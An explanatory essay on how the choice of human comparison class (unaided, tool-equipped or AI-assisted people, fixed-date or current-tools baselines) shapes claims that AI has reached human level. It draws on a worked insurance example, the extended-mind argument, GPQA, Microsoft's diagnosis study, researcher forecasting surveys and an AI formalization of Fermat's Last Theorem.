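# Should AI Milestones Be Measured Against Unaided or AI-Assisted Humans?

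## Milestones and the humans AI is compared with

Researchers, companies and forecasters often measure progress in artificial intelligence by comparing machines with people, as when they describe translation as "human-level" or say a program matches experts at reading X-rays. A milestone is a stated level of AI performance whose arrival date people forecast or declare. The best-known is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The result of comparing AI with people depends partly on whether the people work unaided, with ordinary software and web search, or with an AI of their own.

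Suppose an insurance company takes 100 old claims. A panel of senior staff has already agreed whether the policy covers each loss and how much the company owes. The company gives the claims to a new AI system, which gets 80 right. It then gives the same claims to four groups of its claims handlers, all equally experienced and with the same time per claim. The groups are large enough that chance doesn't affect the results.

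| What the handlers may use | Their average score | Verdict on the AI, which scores 80 |
|---|---|---|
| The claim, the policy, pencil and paper | 62 | The AI wins |
| Also a spreadsheet, the company's archive of past decisions and web search, but no AI | 74 | The AI wins |
| All of that, and the AI assistant the company bought last year | 80 | A tie |
| All of that, but with the new AI system in place of last year's | 86 | The AI loses |

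The AI and the claims are the same in every row, yet the AI's maker could truthfully announce that it beats experienced professionals, and the handlers' union could truthfully say it does not.

The comparison class of a milestone is the people, with their permitted tools, whose performance the AI has to match or beat. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on the tasks given to the AI, so the company now has four baselines. A baseline comes from a particular test, so it can misrepresent the comparison class, which is part of the milestone's definition. If the company had tested only trainees, 74 would be a poor estimate of how "experienced handlers with ordinary software" perform.

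The handlers in the first row are unaided humans, who work without software, search or AI, though these handlers do have pencil and paper. Those in the second row are equipped humans, who have ordinary software, reference works and web search but no AI assistant. Those in the last two rows are AI-assisted humans, who can consult an AI or give it work during the task.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reviews how examiners dealt with the introduction of books, calculators and simulated software into tests. Someone using those tools still has to decide what to look up or work out, whereas an AI assistant can often do the whole task. A handler with the new system could paste in every claim, send back the answers unread and score about 80. A baseline of AI-assisted people is therefore partly a measurement of the AI, and depends a good deal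 on which AI they use.

That is why the last two rows of the table differ. Handlers with last year's assistant supply a fixed-date baseline, which compares the AI with people using the tools available in a named year. Handlers with the new system supply a current-tools baseline, which compares it with people using the best tools available on the day of the test. If the company repeats the exercise in a year, a newer AI might score 88 alone and lift the handlers who use it to 91. The newer AI would clearly beat the old fixed-date baseline of 80, which the earlier AI only tied. It would still lose to the current-tools baseline, despite scoring eight points more than the earlier AI. The company couldn't save money by reusing the 86 from the first round, because, as Peh and colleagues point out about tests that allow AI, a change of model makes a different test.

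Cycling once kept both kinds of record. Eddy Merckx rode 49.431 km in an hour in 1972, and later riders on more aerodynamic machines went much farther. In 1997 the sport's governing body split the record into one list for riders on roughly Merckx's equipment and another for those on modern machines. Chris Boardman's 56.375 km from 1996 went on the modern list. In 2000 he rode 49.441 km on a traditional bicycle, ten metres more than Merckx.

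### What real milestones specify

Definitions of human-level AI have often been vague about which humans AI is compared with. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions of AGI and complained that many leave open "what tasks?" and "which people?". Their own scheme compares AI with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing counts only people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median of this group, and an "Expert" system at least as well as the 90th percentile. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, attribute part of the contradiction between headlines about AI and human ability to the same two choices, the tasks tested and the people sampled. Neither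 choice can explain why the insurance results varied with the tools used, because the company used one set of claims and one kind of handler throughout.

Some milestones do specify whether the humans AI is compared with can use tools. In 2024, OpenAI told its staff about a five-level scale of AI progress. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that the second level means solving basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate-level education "who doesn't have access to any tools".

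A Metaculus forecasting question, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Taboo human-level intelligence*, describes a two-hour exam in which a machine competes against three graduate students. Both sides may use the internet but may not consult other people, and the machine is assumed not to be available online. The question is clearly meant to compare the machine with humans who have the internet but not the machine's help. Taken literally, though, the wording would now let the students use a different AI assistant.

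Other definitions don't specify whether the humans can use AI. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives expected dates for an AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". A top expert using the best AI of the day would be much harder to match than the same expert working alone. This difference can dominate the forecast for anyone who expects such systems within a few years. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, estimates that on short timelines, changing the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple the median forecast.

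Test designers have begun to treat the tools that human participants use as part of the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological abilities, requires any summary with a human baseline to state at least how much time participants had and what resources they could use, such as internet access or specialised design software. Those resources already include AI in some tests. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can build other AI systems, let its human participants use Claude Code, a commercial AI coding assistant.

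### Three questions behind a milestone

People who ask whether AI has reached human level may want to know how capable the machine is, whether it can replace workers as they work today, or whether people still add anything. Each question may need a different comparison.

Capability here means what a system could do if its owner spared no expense. AI Impacts (2014), a research group that studies AI forecasts, distinguishes AI that can reproduce what a human does at any cost from AI that can do so at a human's cost. The group considers the first the relevant notion for concerns such as whether an AI will use illicit means to acquire resources. It might seem obvious that a test of pure capability should deny tools to both the AI and the human. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doing so in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind: if a system can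 search the web during a test of its memory for historical events, the score reflects its searching rather than its memory.

By contrast, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) argues that testing a tool-using AI without its tools is like measuring the intelligence of a literate person who is not allowed to write anything down. It holds that if AI is compared with people, they too should have the tools characteristic of human reasoning, which it says now include language models. The two sides disagree about whether a capability belongs to the mind alone or to the mind together with its tools, and a test score cannot settle that.

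The question about replacement is more practical. The insurance company's handlers don't work with only a pencil, so the figure of 62 is of little use to its managers, who need to know how the handlers work now. If the handlers use spreadsheets and the archive, the relevant figure is 74 and the AI is better. If most of them already use last year's assistant all day, the relevant figure is 80. Price matters too, because an AI that decides claims as well as a handler but costs ten times the wage would not replace anyone. AI Impacts treats the human-cost notion as the one that bears on the labour market.

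Replacement does not require equal quality either. AI Impacts imagines an AI that displaces every hairdresser while giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply, and asks whether that would count as human-level. The same question could arise at the insurance company. It might dismiss its handlers and use the new system alone, which gets 80 decisions in a hundred right, knowing that handlers with the system get 86, because the six extra correct decisions save less than the handlers' wages.

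Comparing the machine alone with the machine and people together shows whether people still add anything. Cotra bases a set of milestones on this comparison by asking how much output a whole sector of the economy would lose if its human workers vanished. Farming would lose all of it, because tractors need drivers, and the loss has been 100% in every major sector so far. A sector reaches adequacy when the loss first drops below 100% and machines can barely keep it going by themselves. It reaches parity when removing the AI systems would slow it more than removing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Cotra gives chess as an example of a field already at supremacy, because the human member of a human-computer team, once an asset in what players called centaur chess, is now "pure deadweight".

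These terms also apply to the insurance claims if correct decisions are counted as output. Handlers with the new system score 86. Handlers alone score 74, a loss of 12 points, and the system alone scores 80, a loss of 6. The task is therefore past parity but short of supremacy. The two losses need not add up to any particular total, because the work often depends on both people and machines. Modern farms, for example, would lose most of their yield without machinery and all of it without people.

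In this case, the AI outperforms equipped handlers, and handlers still improve on its work. These findings are compatible, but someone who hears only that "AI has passed human level at insurance claims" is likely to infer that handlers have nothing to contribute.

### Earlier training, and help for the machine

The comparison classes so far concern what people can use during the task. An AI can also affect a person before the task. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, separated effects *with* a technology, which appear while a person works with it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it.

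Suppose a handler in the pencil-and-paper group spent the previous year practising with an AI tutor. She counts as unaided because she has no software, search or AI during the test, but the tutor may have raised her score by several points. Another handler may have grown rusty after letting an assistant decide every routine claim for years, which will lower his score. So even the unaided baseline can shift as AI spreads, although the rules of the test stay the same. Peh and colleagues include both an assisted and an unaided stage in their tests of how well people work with AI. Candidates first produce a piece of work with a live assistant. After they submit it, the examiners switch the assistant off and ask questions about what the work says.

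The AI's score of 80 in the insurance example also depends on what help it had. It may have had a calculator and the company's archive of past decisions, or only the claim and the policy. If it scores 80 with the archive but 70 without it, then at 70 it still beats the pencil-and-paper group but loses to the equipped one. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the underlying model from the software around it. They concede that, awkwardly, a model then seems to become more intelligent when engineers improve that software, much as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. For a baseline to be fair, they require at least that the human participants get the same tools as the AI.

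That rule works for archives and calculators. It gives less guidance when the help is a person or an AI. Somebody may have rephrased the harder claims for the system, or picked the best of five answers, and a definition has to state whether that is allowed. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone that AI researchers have forecast in a series of surveys, excludes such help by requiring "unaided machines". Without such a clause, a handler and the new system can count either as a human who consults an AI or as an AI whose answers a human corrects. The company counts their score of 86 as human performance, but a vendor selling "AI with expert review" could report it as its product's score.

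## What counts as an unaided human

A tester who wants to measure unaided people first has to decide what counts as an aid. Alan Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* says that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who keeps to strict discipline is "in effect a universal machine". A universal machine is the idealised computer that Turing, a mathematician, had described in 1936, which can carry out any step-by-step procedure once it has the instructions. Without the paper, pencil and rubber, the man soon runs out of memory. For example, one way to check whether a formula in logic is true in all circumstances is to write out every combination of true and false for its component statements. Ten statements give 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, which anybody patient could work through on paper but hardly anybody could work through in their head.

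Logicians also allow paper and pencil. Under the definition in *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an "effective method" must demand no insight, and a human must be able to carry it out "unaided by any machinery except paper and pencil". Before electronic computers, many thousands of people in business, government and research worked this way, doing calculations by rote under the job title "computer".

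So the standard unaided human in logic has a tool, pencil and paper, that greatly improves performance. Paper may seem acceptable because it holds only what the person has written on it. A calculator carries out steps that the person would otherwise have to do, and a textbook supplies facts that the person may never have known. A tester could reasonably draw the line at either, but she can't claim to exclude everything outside the body if she allows pencil and paper.

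### Otto's notebook

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that the mind can extend beyond the body. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape fits. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They think the implant's rotation is clearly part of the player's thinking, and they ask why rotation with the button should count differently when the obvious difference is that it happens outside the skull.

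Under what philosophers call the parity principle, part of the outside world counts as part of a person's thinking when it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head.

Their best-known example applies the idea to memory. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook he carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address, and goes too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as her memory guides hers. If he had written "51st Street" by mistake, he would have gone there instead, although nothing inside his head would have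 been different.

Banning notes in an exam would not affect Inga, who relies on her memory. But if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto's notebook is part of his mind, the examiner would be testing him with part of his mind removed.

A natural objection is that notebooks are too easy to lose. On this view, which Clark and Chalmers call the Naked Mind, a person's real mental abilities are only those she can bring to any task, anywhere. Clark and Chalmers agree that these abilities are of interest in their own right, but they reply that portability matters only because it makes a resource reliable, and outside resources can be reliable too. The philosopher Brie Gertler, summarising their argument, gives the example of a calculator that its owner keeps clipped to her at all times and uses consistently. Brains also fail sometimes, as in sleep or drunkenness, but we still count a sleeper's memories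 as her own.

This is a good reply on Otto's behalf, but it gives a test designer limited help. Clark and Chalmers point to four features of his case. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at the information easily, he trusts it automatically, and he accepted each entry as true when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that the last feature is necessary. They expect the internet to lack several of these features for most people. A doctor's own notes therefore have a good claim to be part of the doctor, unlike a web page she has never seen before.

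"The Extended Mind" argues that a notebook can be part of a person's mind, using the example of Otto, who relies on his notebook for memory and trusts it automatically. Someone who asks an AI assistant about everything and never doubts its replies is much like Otto, but someone who checks each answer is not. It would be odd to let only the first person use the assistant during a test. So even a tester who accepts the paper's argument has to choose which tools to allow based on the test's purpose.

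### Equal conditions and the absorbed library

A tester can try to avoid the question of where a person ends by applying one rule to both people and machines. Burnell and colleagues propose ranking each AI system against a broad sample of adults on ten abilities, including memory, attention and reasoning. They want people and machines to have the same tools, instructions and answer format, and to see the same worked examples, if any. If only the machine saw worked examples, its higher score for reasoning might be due to them.

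Exact matching isn't always possible, because people and machines take in information differently. A language model receives text directly, whereas a person has to make out the letters on a page. Burnell and colleagues deal with this by asking that an AI understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it by eye. This compares what each can do with the same material after receiving it in its own way.

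A harder case is when one side has already learned the material. Suppose a language model trained on most of a medical library takes a diagnosis test against a doctor who is not allowed to consult books. Neither looks anything up during the test, so the conditions are formally equal.

One can fairly argue that they are equal in substance too. The doctor also spent years reading medical books, and she is allowed to use what she remembers from them. Burnell and colleagues count medical knowledge as part of memory, one of the abilities they want to measure, so if the model remembers more, a test of memory should show that.

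The parity principle suggests a different answer. If the model had the library in a searchable file instead of having trained on it, most examiners would call the file a tool and would either remove it or give the doctor a copy. Training puts much of the same content into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. If the function of stored information matters and its location doesn't, moving the content from the file to the parameters shouldn't make an unfair advantage fair. The closed-book rule takes away the doctor's books but leaves the model with much of their content.

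A model's weights aren't equivalent to a library, though. A model doesn't retain an exact copy of all its training text, and it can get a drug dose wrong much as a person working from memory can. Giving a doctor the library would let her look up the exact dose, which the closed-book model can't do.

Whether the closed-book rule is fair depends on the ability being tested. It suits a test of medical memory, but it makes a test of reasoning about patients partly a test of recall, and the model's advantage in recall may decide the result. A tester could give both sides the same books or, better, run the test with and without them and see how much the gap in scores changes. Burnell and colleagues also recommend keeping test questions private, so that a system can't have seen the answers in training. That is a sensible precaution against memorised answers, but it doesn't remove what the system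 learned from textbooks.

Some studies don't even apply the same rules to both sides. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) compares nine clinicians with an AI system on 110 cases covering 12 rare diseases. Both sides received the same patient records. The clinicians had no references or tools, but the AI system had GraphRAG, a method for looking up material in an organised store of knowledge while composing an answer, in addition to what it had learned in training.

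### Outsiders with the whole web

Results from a well-known 2023 test suggest that access to knowledge can be a poor substitute for having learned it, so letting people use a library may not settle what counts as an unaided human.

For *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues tested two groups of people on difficult multiple-choice questions that specialists had written in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were pursuing a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the experts recognised in hindsight. Highly skilled people from outside the field got 34%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. These non-experts spent more than half an hour on each question on average and could search the web freely, but could not use an AI assistant.

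The outsiders had web access, which raised their scores by at most nine points over guessing. Most of the relevant science was presumably online, but they couldn't find, understand and apply it in the time they spent. The questions were designed to be "Google-proof", so the scores understate how much the web helps with ordinary questions. But they do show that equipment and expertise are separate parts of a comparison class. On these questions, "skilled people with web access" was a far easier standard to beat than "experts", even though it sounds demanding.

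The best system in the original 2023 paper, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, scored 39%, ahead of the non-experts with web access but 26 points behind the experts. By the end of 2025, both Google and OpenAI had models that scored above 90% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 of the most reliable questions, which leaves little room to tell the best models apart.

### Microsoft's doctors without books

The best-known dispute over an unaided baseline comes from medicine. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is software that has a language model simulate a panel of doctors. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that MAI-DxO had diagnosed difficult cases over four times as accurately as experienced physicians.

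*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which uses 304 unusually hard teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals a finding only when someone asks for it. If someone orders a test that the original doctors never did, the Gatekeeper makes up a result consistent with the rest of the case, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the line of questioning was wrong. Another model compares the diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if treatment would be largely the same.

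The 21 physicians practised in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They used the same text interface as the AI and had no time limit, though they spent only 11.8 minutes per case on average.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without outside resources | 19.9% | $2,963 |
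| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 in MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models, both now well behind the state of the art. The costs are estimates for physician visits and tests. The AI systems worked through all 304 cases and the physicians only the latest 56, but this didn't favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on those 56 than on the full set. The most accurate physician scored 41%, below GPT-4o.

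These physicians could order an MRI scan or a biopsy, but Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical information. They banned search engines because the original cases are online, so a search might have turned up the answer, and because some search engines show AI-written summaries. They banned language models because they wanted to assess the doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities", and the results of a doctor who used a model would partly reflect the model. In *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's announcement of the results, King and Nori (2025) acknowledge that the doctors also worked without colleagues or textbooks. They present these conditions as allowing a fair comparison with "raw human performance".

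The risk of leaked answers is a good reason to ban open web search but a weaker reason to ban books, because a textbook printed before a case appeared can't contain its answer. Microsoft could have given doctors a fixed collection of older reference works without exposing the answers. The ban on textbooks therefore makes sense mainly if the aim is to measure what doctors can do from memory.

Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, object that the test removed textbooks, imaging resources and discussion with colleagues, which are central to modern medicine. They also say that 21 generalists are too few to support broad conclusions about human diagnosis, and that the cases were deliberately atypical. The small sample seems the least serious of these complaints. The physicians produced 764 diagnoses and the best of them scored 41%, so a larger group of similar generalists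 would be unlikely to reach 80%. Specialists might do much better, and in practice a generalist would often refer such a patient to one.

Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI with both broad and deep knowledge should be compared with individual physicians or with a hospital-like team of generalists and specialists. The question is especially relevant to MAI-DxO, in which a single model plays five roles on a panel, including a doctor who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who vetoes expensive tests of little value. But the panel explains little of MAI-DxO's lead over individual physicians, because o3 scored 78.6% without it.

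A later trial gives some idea of how much internet search helps doctors. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, asked physicians in neurology, internal medicine and paediatrics from 28 hospitals to diagnose five rare-disease cases each. The 40 in the control group got 11.5% right unaided in the first stage and 28.0% with the internet in the second. Another 36 had the internet and a specialised AI in the second stage, and rose from 13.3% to 49.4%. No group worked unaided in the second stage, so the trial can't show how much of the control group's improvement came from searching rather than other differences between the stages.

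The control group scored about 2.4 times as high with internet access. If Microsoft's physicians had improved in the same proportion, without finding the published answers, they would have reached about 48%, still more than 30 points below the budget version of MAI-DxO. This estimate is rough because the cases were different and the physicians in the later trial had a median of four years' experience instead of twelve. Specialist colleagues might also have helped far more than the web. Still, the estimate suggests that the ban on outside resources explains a considerable part of the gap, but not all of it.

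A test on more ordinary cases gives some support to the complaint about atypical ones. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026), a study by the developers of the medical AI Doctorina, used 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. Doctorina's first-choice diagnosis matched the reference in 82.0% of cases, against 57.0% for eight physicians. The AI was again clearly ahead, but by 25 points instead of 60. A claim of "four times as accurate" therefore depends heavily on the *New England Journal* cases, which hardly any generalist could be expected to solve alone.

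### For and against the unaided comparison

The best argument for testing people without tools is that the result is easier to interpret. When a doctor makes a diagnosis from memory, her score reflects her own ability. If she used a search engine, part of the score would come from the searching, as it would for an AI that searched the web during a memory test. Clark and Chalmers allow for this kind of testing, since they accept that the abilities we always carry with us deserve study.

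Unaided scores are also easier to compare across years. GPQA's outsiders had the web of 2023 and no AI assistant. If a researcher repeated the exercise today under the same written rule, an ordinary search could return an AI-written answer, which was a secondary reason for Microsoft's ban on search. She would have to turn those answers off, and even then much of the web would have changed. A closed-book exam can keep the same rules and tools in 2023 and 2033, although people may have learned differently in the meantime, perhaps with an AI tutor. If an AI passes a fixed unaided standard and a later AI passes it by more, the machines have improved, and nobody has to work out how much the humans' software improved too.

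But almost nobody works unaided. Nori and colleagues concede that physicians in practice can use search engines, colleagues, textbooks, language models and electronic records that often contain care guidelines. Their figure of 20% is therefore a poor estimate of how often patients with such illnesses get the right diagnosis, and it would be no more useful to a hospital's managers than the pencil-and-paper score was to the managers of the insurance company.

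Taking tools away also may not reveal a person's "raw" ability. Clark and Chalmers point out that people learn with tools around them, and that their brains develop in ways that complement those tools. A doctor who trained with reference works has learned which facts to memorise and which to look up. Without the references, she is doing a job she never prepared for, and her closed-book score partly reflects her sensible choice about what to memorise. If she had expected to work from memory, she would have memorised more and might well score higher.

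The effect of removing tools also varies by task. Doctors facing rare diseases more than doubled their score when they had the internet, while people answering GPQA questions outside their own field scored only slightly above chance even with the web. Because no standard amount can be added to an unaided score to estimate how people would do with tools, someone has to test them with those tools.

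## What forecasting definitions say about help to humans and to machines

Forecasters who ask when AI will reach human level have to decide whether the humans and the machines can get help. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), carried over from a 2016 survey, requires that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to ignore advantages that come simply from being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, and to think about what is feasible rather than what businesses adopt.

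In the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), "unaided" describes the machines. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the project's own summary, makes this clear by paraphrasing HLMI as AI that can do every task "unaided". The definition places no such limit on the workers, who might have a spreadsheet, a search engine or an AI of their own.

AI Impacts once remarked that companies already pay more for some machines than for a person, so in a sense even a microscope might be "super-human". The word "unaided" is clearly meant to exclude machines like this, which need a person to use them. There is no equivalent restriction on the workers. AI Impacts lists several points to settle when defining human-level AI, including its running cost and availability, but not the humans' tools.

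### Workers with and without AI

HLMI can be read as requiring the machine to beat either workers who have no AI but keep their other software, or workers who have the best AI of the day.

In the insurance example, the new system (80) already beats handlers without AI (74), so it meets the first reading for this task if it also costs less than a handler. On the second reading, it must beat handlers who use the system themselves (86). Cost is then almost no obstacle, since employing such a handler means paying a wage as well as paying for the system. Quality is a severe obstacle, because HLMI covers every task, and a single task on which people still improve the machine's work would postpone it. Taken literally, the second reading may even be impossible to satisfy, because a worker who hands in the machine's answer unchanged will tie with it.

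The first reading fits the sentence a little better. The sentence contrasts unaided machines with human workers, and that contrast is weaker if the workers can use the machines too. The wording also dates from 2016, when few workers had a useful AI assistant. But "more cheaply" suggests an employer deciding whom or what to pay, and an employer compares a machine with the staff as they actually work. By October 2023, some staff were using ChatGPT. The researchers who answered may well have differed on whether the workers had AI help, in which case the survey's average date combines forecasts of two different events.

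### Tasks, occupations and a 69-year gap

Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about the full automation of labour, which arrives when unaided machines can carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition also doesn't specify what tools the workers have, but an occupation is harder to imagine without its tools than a task is. A radiologist can read one scan with the software switched off, but the job as a whole includes using software, which increasingly means AI. Someone thinking about occupations may therefore adopt the second reading without noticing.

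The combined answers to the two questions gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation by 2116. These forecasts are three years old, so they are weak evidence of when either will now happen. The gap is still instructive, because a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every job. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also put full automation more than sixty years after HLMI.

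The survey can't show whether the workers' tools caused this gap, because neither question mentioned them. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. They point out that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about full automation had also just forecast automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate could easily lead someone to forecast a later date.

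Another comparison in the same survey is cleaner because respondents were randomly assigned to one of two question formats. Some gave the probability of HLMI within a stated number of years, and others gave the number of years until HLMI reached a stated probability. Both groups read the same definition, but the first group's answers put the 50% point 34 years away and the second group's put it 17 years away. If the question format can double the estimate, forecasters have good reason to worry about letting each respondent assume their own comparison class.

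### Definitions that name a year

The simplest solution is to compare machines with the humans of a fixed year. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, run mostly in late 2019, that did this. The abstract describes the milestone as machines doing almost every task "humans are able to do currently", which fixes the list of tasks but could still allow the people doing them to acquire better tools. The survey question was stricter, requiring machines to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task in 2019". The tasks came from O*NET, a large database of what current occupations involve.

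This is a fixed-date baseline, so a forecaster who reads the question carefully can ignore every tool that workers have gained since that date. A typical office worker in 2019 had a computer and a search engine but no assistant that could draft a report. The comparison class is therefore close to the equipped human, although some people, such as translators, already used AI in their work.

Zhang and colleagues tightened the human side of the definition but loosened the machine side. They dropped the word "unaided" and the requirement that machines be cheaper, and asked only what machines are "collectively able" to do. That phrase allows different machines to handle different tasks, and it doesn't clearly exclude a machine whose work a person has to correct.

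The forecast barely differed despite these seemingly substantial changes. The 2019 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2060, and the same analysis of the 2016 survey, which used the "unaided machines" wording, gives 2058. This is weak evidence that the wording doesn't matter, because the respondents were mostly different people answering three years later, and those differences could have cancelled out an effect of the wording. Zhang and colleagues also asked 49 of the 2016 respondents the question with the old wording again. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be due to chance.

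A definition can easily address help to both humans and machines, as one of the narrower milestones in the 2019 survey does. It requires a "fully autonomous" system to defeat the best human team in the final of a hacking contest at the DEF CON security conference, with the team "not making substantial use of AI tools themselves". Respondents could disagree about what counts as "substantial", but it was clear that the humans were not free to use the same AI. Another milestone, finding a serious flaw in widely used software, requires only that a machine-learning system do so "primarily" by itself, so a person could help.

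Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a more recent survey, conducted in April and May 2026, of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. This definition also names a year, as the human standard is "based on 2025 performance". Running the system may cost up to five times as much as the human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median dates are 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

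"In 2019" and "based on 2025 performance" both tie the human standard to a year, but the standards differ because by 2025 many professionals, especially programmers, did part of their work with AI. A 90th-percentile programmer in 2025 probably used AI, like the insurance handlers with last year's assistant. The 2025 standard therefore includes some AI help, which varies by occupation, but it won't rise as assistants improve.

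A footnote in the same article describes the milestone as the first year in which a commercial system outperforms "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best and doesn't specify which year's humans to use for comparison. A panellist using this version could reasonably picture a leading scientist of 2040 working with the AI of 2040, and would expect the milestone much later.

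### Time limits and driver assistance

Some definitions of AGI limit the humans' time instead. In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-hour AGI, for example, has to beat experts who have an hour per task. The idea is related to the time horizon, which measures an AI's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

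The one-sentence definition doesn't specify the experts' tools, and time and tools can substitute for each other. Suppose a lawyer needs eight hours to draft a contract, or one hour with an AI assistant to produce an equally good one. An AI that drafts slightly better contracts would beat lawyers who have eight hours and no AI. It could still lose to lawyers who have eight hours and the assistant, because they could spend the remaining seven hours improving the draft. In that case, contract drafting would count towards the AI being an eight-hour AGI only if the definition compares it with unaided experts.

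Morris and colleagues, whose levels of AGI rank systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform, say that the tools those adults should have depend on the task. They give the example of a self-driving car, which they would compare with a driver who has modern safety aids, some of them based on AI, because the car would replace that driver. This approach is sensible for a decision about cars, but for a forecast that covers thousands of tasks, someone has to choose a comparison class for each one.

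Dan Hendrycks and colleagues are more concerned with the machine's tools. Their 2025 paper *A Definition of AGI* sets the standard at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tests a system on separate abilities such as reasoning and memory. Like Burnell and colleagues, they don't want the use of a search tool to be mistaken for memory. So a system that does a job well with search could still fall short of their standard, even though an employer might find nothing wrong with its work.

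### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Help for machines has become a practical issue in mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step, including the many that mathematicians skip because they seem obvious. The AI company Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its Claude models had formalized a proof of the theorem. Dozens of agents, copies of a model working in parallel, wrote 13 million lines of Lean over 11 days in August.

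People supplied very little of the mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* states that they wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem, and otherwise commented on priorities or offered encouragement. For example, Tianyi Peng, the researcher who directed the run, wrote "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority", which told the agents to start soon on a particular object in algebraic geometry. The agents wrote the intermediate statements, checked each other's work on them, and proved about 29,500 theorems.

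People contributed more to organising the work. In earlier attempts, the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which statements depend on which, so that an agent can see what needs proving next. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, says that Peng and three others built the platform, and credits the platform with making the proof possible.

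The agents also followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof published by other mathematicians, relied on Lean's community library, and adapted 106 files from earlier projects. This seems fair, because human formalizers have the same material. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, whose project supplied some of those files, has a five-year grant to formalize the theorem. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that the result is uninformative about mathematics but very informative about what formalization can now do.

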